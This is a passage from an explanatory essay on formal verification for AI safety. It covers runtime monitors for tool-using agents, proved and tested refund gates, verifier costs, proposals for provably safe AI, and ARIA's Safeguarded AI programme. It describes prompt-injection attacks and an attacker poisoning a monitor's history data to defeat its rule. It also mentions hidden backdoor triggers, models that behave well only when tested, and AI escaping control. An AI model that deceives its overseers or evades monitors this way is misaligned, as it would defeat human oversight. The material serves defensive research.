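A monitor can evaluate its rules perfectly and still be of little use. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. They used two collections of attacks. AgentDojo contains tasks in which text from outside is meant to make the agent do something harmful, and STAC contains chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one.

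They wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing settings. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o:

| Recorded runs | Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 | 70.1% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks | 123 | 36 | 29.3% |

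Two other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so a bug in MonPoly probably didn't cause the misses. The problem was the information in the records. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so no risky action could satisfy a rule, and the monitor flagged actions of certain types, with the same results a keyword search would have given. None of the records contain real timestamps either, so they can't be used to test rules such as "within 24 hours of the customer's consent".

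The monitor raised fewer false alarms with a rule that used the history. For banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues had it flag a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 runs by many models the change removed 75 false alarms.

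But the history has to be trustworthy. An attacker who could write into the data the monitor read defeated the first version of this rule in 94% of the flagged banking runs. A stricter version, which trusted a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made, withstood every attack tried and detected just as much. The refund gate likewise takes verified(o) from the identity check, never from the conversation.

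Kekatos and colleagues worked with recorded runs, so they measured which ones a monitor would flag but could not measure what the agents would have done after a refusal.

### What enforcement costs

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran agents with a verifier in place. They did 2,970 runs, using two small open-weight models on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The verifier was a second copy of the same language model with the benchmark's rules in its prompt, so it relied on the model's judgment and had no proof that it would enforce the rules. In its best setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, it intercepted 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke a rule.

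A task counted as safely completed if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking any rule:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
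| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In a third design, the verifier did not have the benchmark's rules. That design produced the only result above 5%, which was 5.3% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks.

Safe completion rates were as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. The models also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even when unsafe completions were counted. The clearest drawback was extra computation, as the designs with a verifier, which also included a separate planning step, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

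Dantas and colleagues summarise this study as showing that enforcement reduces safe completion, but the table does not support that. They do rate the certainty of the claim as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They start each claim at "High" and lower it one level for each kind of weakness. This one lost three levels because the study had limitations, its setting was narrow and there was no second study.

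The two claims rated "Moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually write well-formed temporal logic. The claims rated "Very Low" include perfect compliance under runtime enforcement and fast detection of defects in workflows. These grades apply to measurements. Repeating an experiment doesn't make a theorem about a gate more certain, although the theorem's assumptions may need testing in each new system.

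Newer results suggest that enforcement can cost much less. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench and on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents:

| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: runs in which a judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | – | 12.5% |
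| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | – | 5.9% |

On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and the guarded agents made none. Guarding lowered task success, but explaining each refusal recovered about half of the loss. The language model used as a judge still reported violations because it also applied rules that nobody had formalised, and it may have made mistakes.

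The large loss on DTap occurred mainly because the agents had permission to read records but not to change anything, so they could not complete tasks that required a change. In telecom, where the ordinary tasks only involved reading, the guard did not reduce success.

A harness can also offer an alternative to a forbidden call. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, which steers towards a permitted call as the model writes, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the changed call. If the agent requests a $40 refund when only $30 is left to refund, the program could propose $30, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It repaired 88 of 252 recorded calls that LeanGuard had refused because of their arguments, typically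 in 2 milliseconds, but it is not yet part of the running system.

### A proved gate, a tested gate and a second model

The shop could build its gate in three ways:

| | Proved gate | Tested gate | Second language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No call that the gate handles breaks the formal rules | The gate worked in the tested cases; random tests also limit its failure rate in similar cases | At best, a limit on how often it misses violations in similar cases |
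| Rules it can apply | Rules with a formula | Rules with a formula | Any rule that people can explain in words |
| Effect of repeated attempts | None | May reach a case nobody tested | May eventually get a wrong approval |
| Main assumptions | The formulas, the environment model and the proof checker are right, and no tool bypasses the gate | Future calls resemble the tests, and no tool bypasses the gate | Future cases resemble the labelled examples, and no tool bypasses the judge |

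A tested gate may contain the same code as a proved one, and with only two short rules it may well be correct. But ordinary tests would probably miss the version whose sum wraps round to a negative number, because it fails only on extremely large requests, which an attacker might try.

A judge can assess whether a customer's story is believable, which neither gate can do, but it can also miss violations and block legitimate actions. Ray shows that a judge with a fixed amount of information can reduce missed violations only so far without blocking more legitimate actions. Combining judges that see the same information can't overcome this limit. Calibrating a judge on labelled examples can guarantee a low average rate of misses, but sometimes only by blocking everything, and the guarantee no longer applies once attackers change their behaviour.

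Repeated attempts make this worse, because an attacker needs only one wrong approval. The harness can limit the number of attempts, and a proved gate can enforce that limit.

The shop can use both, with the judge first and the proved gate immediately before the payment service. If the judge wrongly approves a request, the shop may pay for a false claim, but the gate still blocks any refund that lacks an identity check or exceeds the price paid.

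## The argument for building AI safety on proof

The refund gate restricts a language model without anyone having to understand the model. Some researchers want to control much more powerful AI in a similar way, by letting it act only when there is a proof that the action is safe. They worry about harms such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control.

### The two proposals

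*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. However intelligent such a system becomes, it can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, so people could accept proofs from an AI they don't trust.

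The plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and special hardware will not run a program without one. Similar checks would prevent drones from flying and DNA synthesisers from running without a proof of safety. If terrorists tried to design a virus with AI, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones, they would be blocked at each stage for lack of a proof.

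Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs on this hardware to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool wrote its algorithm in Python, and the team proved in Dafny that the algorithm works for all numbers.

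Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

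For the refund agent, these are the environment model, the two rules and the proof. The world model must cover more in this framework because many of the specifications concern outcomes. Rule 2 limits what the agent pays, which the harness can monitor, but a rule that a chatbot's advice never leads to a poisoning requires a model of what people do with the advice.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never happens. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

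| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The judgment of a group of people |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for limited properties |
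| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | AI-written formulas whose parts people have audited |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every situation |

The refund rules are at level 3. A system can mix levels, for instance by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of society.

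The case for building AI safety on such guarantees needs five premises:

1. Testing cannot exclude rare or deliberately provoked failures.
2. People can specify the harms that matter.
3. People can build an adequate model of the relevant part of the world.
4. Someone, or some AI, can find the necessary proofs.
5. The people who deploy AI can be held to the assumptions of the proofs.

### Can testing exclude rare failures?

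Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could also give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a deceptive model might behave well only when it recognises a test. A self-driving car's safety record is a less reliable guide to its future safety if human drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars.

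All this supports the premise, but it doesn't show that proof can replace testing. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticised the proposals, and in the discussion that followed, one reader compared them with chip design, where engineers prove small parts of a chip correct but still need random tests for the whole. Proving a single division unit correct took 7.5 hours of computing. The reader expected testing to remain the method for advanced AI too. Another replied that nobody has to repeat those 7.5 hours, and that AI could turn the engineers' informal reasons for trusting the whole chip into a formal proof.

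That reply has become more convincing since 2024, but tests still find failures that a proof's assumptions exclude, as they did with the jump instruction in SP1 Hypercube.

Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better civil engineering theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for calculating risks from a model, but a weaker one for formal proof, because formal proof was not what made bridges safer.

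### Can people specify the harms?

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements and leaving ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. They think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so this specification has the same weakness as Rule 1. Even a fully verified lock would also open for anyone who guessed its code, and they mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.

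General-purpose AI is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also use a neural network to recognise harm, as at level 4, but the guarantee would cover only the harm that network recognises.

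Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a simpler substitute is often available. For an AI that designs medicines, the specification could limit how dangerous a new molecule can be to people. A substitute works if it is at least as strict as the requirement it replaces, like the shop's rule that refunds go only to the original card. If it leaves gaps, a capable AI or a malicious user may find them.

AI provers help only a little here. They can draft formulas and expose contradictions, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that people still have to know what they want. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count.

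### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The most serious objections are to this premise. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the present state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A DNA synthesiser could check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of how it acts in the human body.

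An older objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that the next revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Dalrymple and colleagues persuasively reply that current theories are extremely reliable in many areas, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within those areas. But they concede that even perfect physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

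They have three replies to the broader objection. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step. Then the real system is safe with a probability of at least:

`(1 − ε)^n`

If the system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million, this guarantees about a 92% probability of safety for a day but only 7% for 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction need not cause harm. Still, someone has to justify the value of ε, and there may be no good way to estimate it for a new disease or an economy influenced by AI.

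Their second reply is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI needs to predict the outcome of only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

Finally, they argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helped with the refund agent. But an explicit model may show only that no useful guarantee is available.

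Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model of people could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting what they will do. The refund proof holds whatever customers write because the gate controls the payment. A chatbot doesn't control what happens after it gives advice. If the model allows people to do anything with that advice, almost any useful answer could lead to harm, and only a chatbot that refuses everything could be proved safe.

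Language models can help write world models as programs that experts can read, but proofs about such a program do not show whether it predicts the world correctly.

### Can the proofs be found?

Progress in AI has strengthened this premise more than the others. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro had to rely on trends, such as AI going from proving 56.5% of the theorems in one collection to proving 82.6%. Omohundro granted, in reply to Dickson, that the limited use of formal methods was some evidence of serious difficulties, but he expected AI to become much better at mathematics. It has since done so, proving security properties of more than a hundred existing libraries and writing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

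Size may still be an obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from limited data, that the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its length. With seL4 as the reference, n lines of code would take:

`20 person-years × (n / 10,000)²`

By this formula, verifying the 40 million lines of Linux would take 320 million person-years, and a tenfold speed-up would let the same team verify only about three times as much code. The formula may overestimate the effort for AI, since it comes mainly from human-written proofs. It gives about 600 person-years for the 55,000 lines of the compression library zlib. In 2026 Claude proved the Linux kernel's own, smaller version of zlib correct as part of a project that took weeks.

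Better provers have not produced a safety proof for a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the need for one by replacing the model with readable code, but extracting a program for addition is much easier than extracting one that can write a legal brief. Hatfield-Dodds adds that verified software would be uncompetitive if people had to use it instead of generally capable AI. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues is more flexible because their verifier can check the AI's outputs one by one and treat the AI as a black box. This works well when the output is a program, but the verifier again needs a world model if the output is advice or a plan for the economy.

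### Can deployment be held to the assumptions?

Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require proof-checking hardware worldwide. They compare this to the approval of medicines, except that enforcement would be automatic. The rule would need to cover nearly all powerful hardware, because someone with an unrestricted computer could run a dangerous model without a proof. Governments would also have to secure the factories that make the chips.

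The premise is quite realistic for a single operator. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to check the world model while the system runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup can take over, as with ModelPlex. An airline or a power company can install such a system and keep it within the conditions its proof assumes.

Getting everyone to do so is a political problem. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before. Better provers could make compliance cheaper, but developers could still choose not to comply. Even free verified software may find few users. miTLS, a verified version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic,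 took ten years to develop but is less widely used than its unverified rival OpenSSL.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction to try to put the framework into practice. It had three parts: a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to train AI that could use them; and applications in areas where failures are dangerous. Nine teams were reported to be working on the applications in April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

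Later that year, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to train its own. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant for the phase would be selected.

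ARIA also cancelled the second round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says ARIA did this because the rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

The tools should let many AI agents work on proofs at once. Ammann describes a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and interfaces that help people audit the specifications. The tools should also support neural certificates, which are useful when a direct proof is too hard to find. For example, to prove that a controller always brings a machine to rest, it is enough to find a quantity that keeps falling until the machine stops. For a swinging pendulum with friction, that quantity is its energy. For a more complicated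 machine, a neural network can learn a suitable quantity, and a separate checker then confirms that it always falls. The search can be unreliable because the checker rejects wrong answers, as in CompCert's register allocation.

So far the programme has mostly produced theory and groundwork, and its toolkit is still being built. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed and others as active. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners.

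As of late 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test their work in each one. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* reports a further funding call with a 31 October deadline and awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The programme ends in late 2027, so it has about a year left to show that verified software can survive these attacks.

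ARIA says it believes in the original vision as strongly as before, but its work has moved from guaranteeing the safety of AI towards using AI to secure other software. This shift fits how the argument's premises have changed, since proofs have become much easier to find and worldwide enforcement looks harder.

### Three positions on the role of proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI safety should be built on proof. Tegmark would make it illegal to deploy AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Dalrymple and colleagues also think their approach is necessary for high-stakes AI, though they accept weaker guarantees than a complete proof. For the worst harms, this position depends on all five premises, and its weakest points are the world model and worldwide enforcement.

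In the letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann takes the more modest position that people should prove the parts with clear boundaries, such as permissions, cryptography, operating systems and hardware. Finding and patching bugs one at a time helps attackers and defenders about equally, but a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. Between 2012 and 2017, a US military research programme called HACMS built verified flight software for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a plan for adoption. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

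This second position has the best evidence behind it. The specifications it needs are short enough to audit, its world model mostly describes a processor or a network, and one organisation can enforce the result on its own machines. It is also relevant to AI safety, because a verified sandbox could contain an agent that nobody has proved safe. But the sandbox can't prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as persuading a person to do something dangerous.

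The third view is that proof is one layer alongside testing and human judgment. The reader who described chip design holds this view, and the seL4 developers work this way. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* takes a similar view. It rejects relying on language models alone, because they hallucinate, and on formal methods alone, because they scale poorly and can't capture every aspect of an unpredictable environment.

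The paper's main example is a car that should never let its owner lock the key inside. GPT-4o wrote a formal model of the locks from an English description, but the model allowed the owner to leave the key in a locked car. A model checker found the sequence of steps that led to this, and GPT-4o used that sequence to correct the conditions for leaving the key and locking the door. The corrected model passed the check. But the check covers only the actions in that model, so if the real car also locks itself after a minute, the owner could still end up outside without the key.
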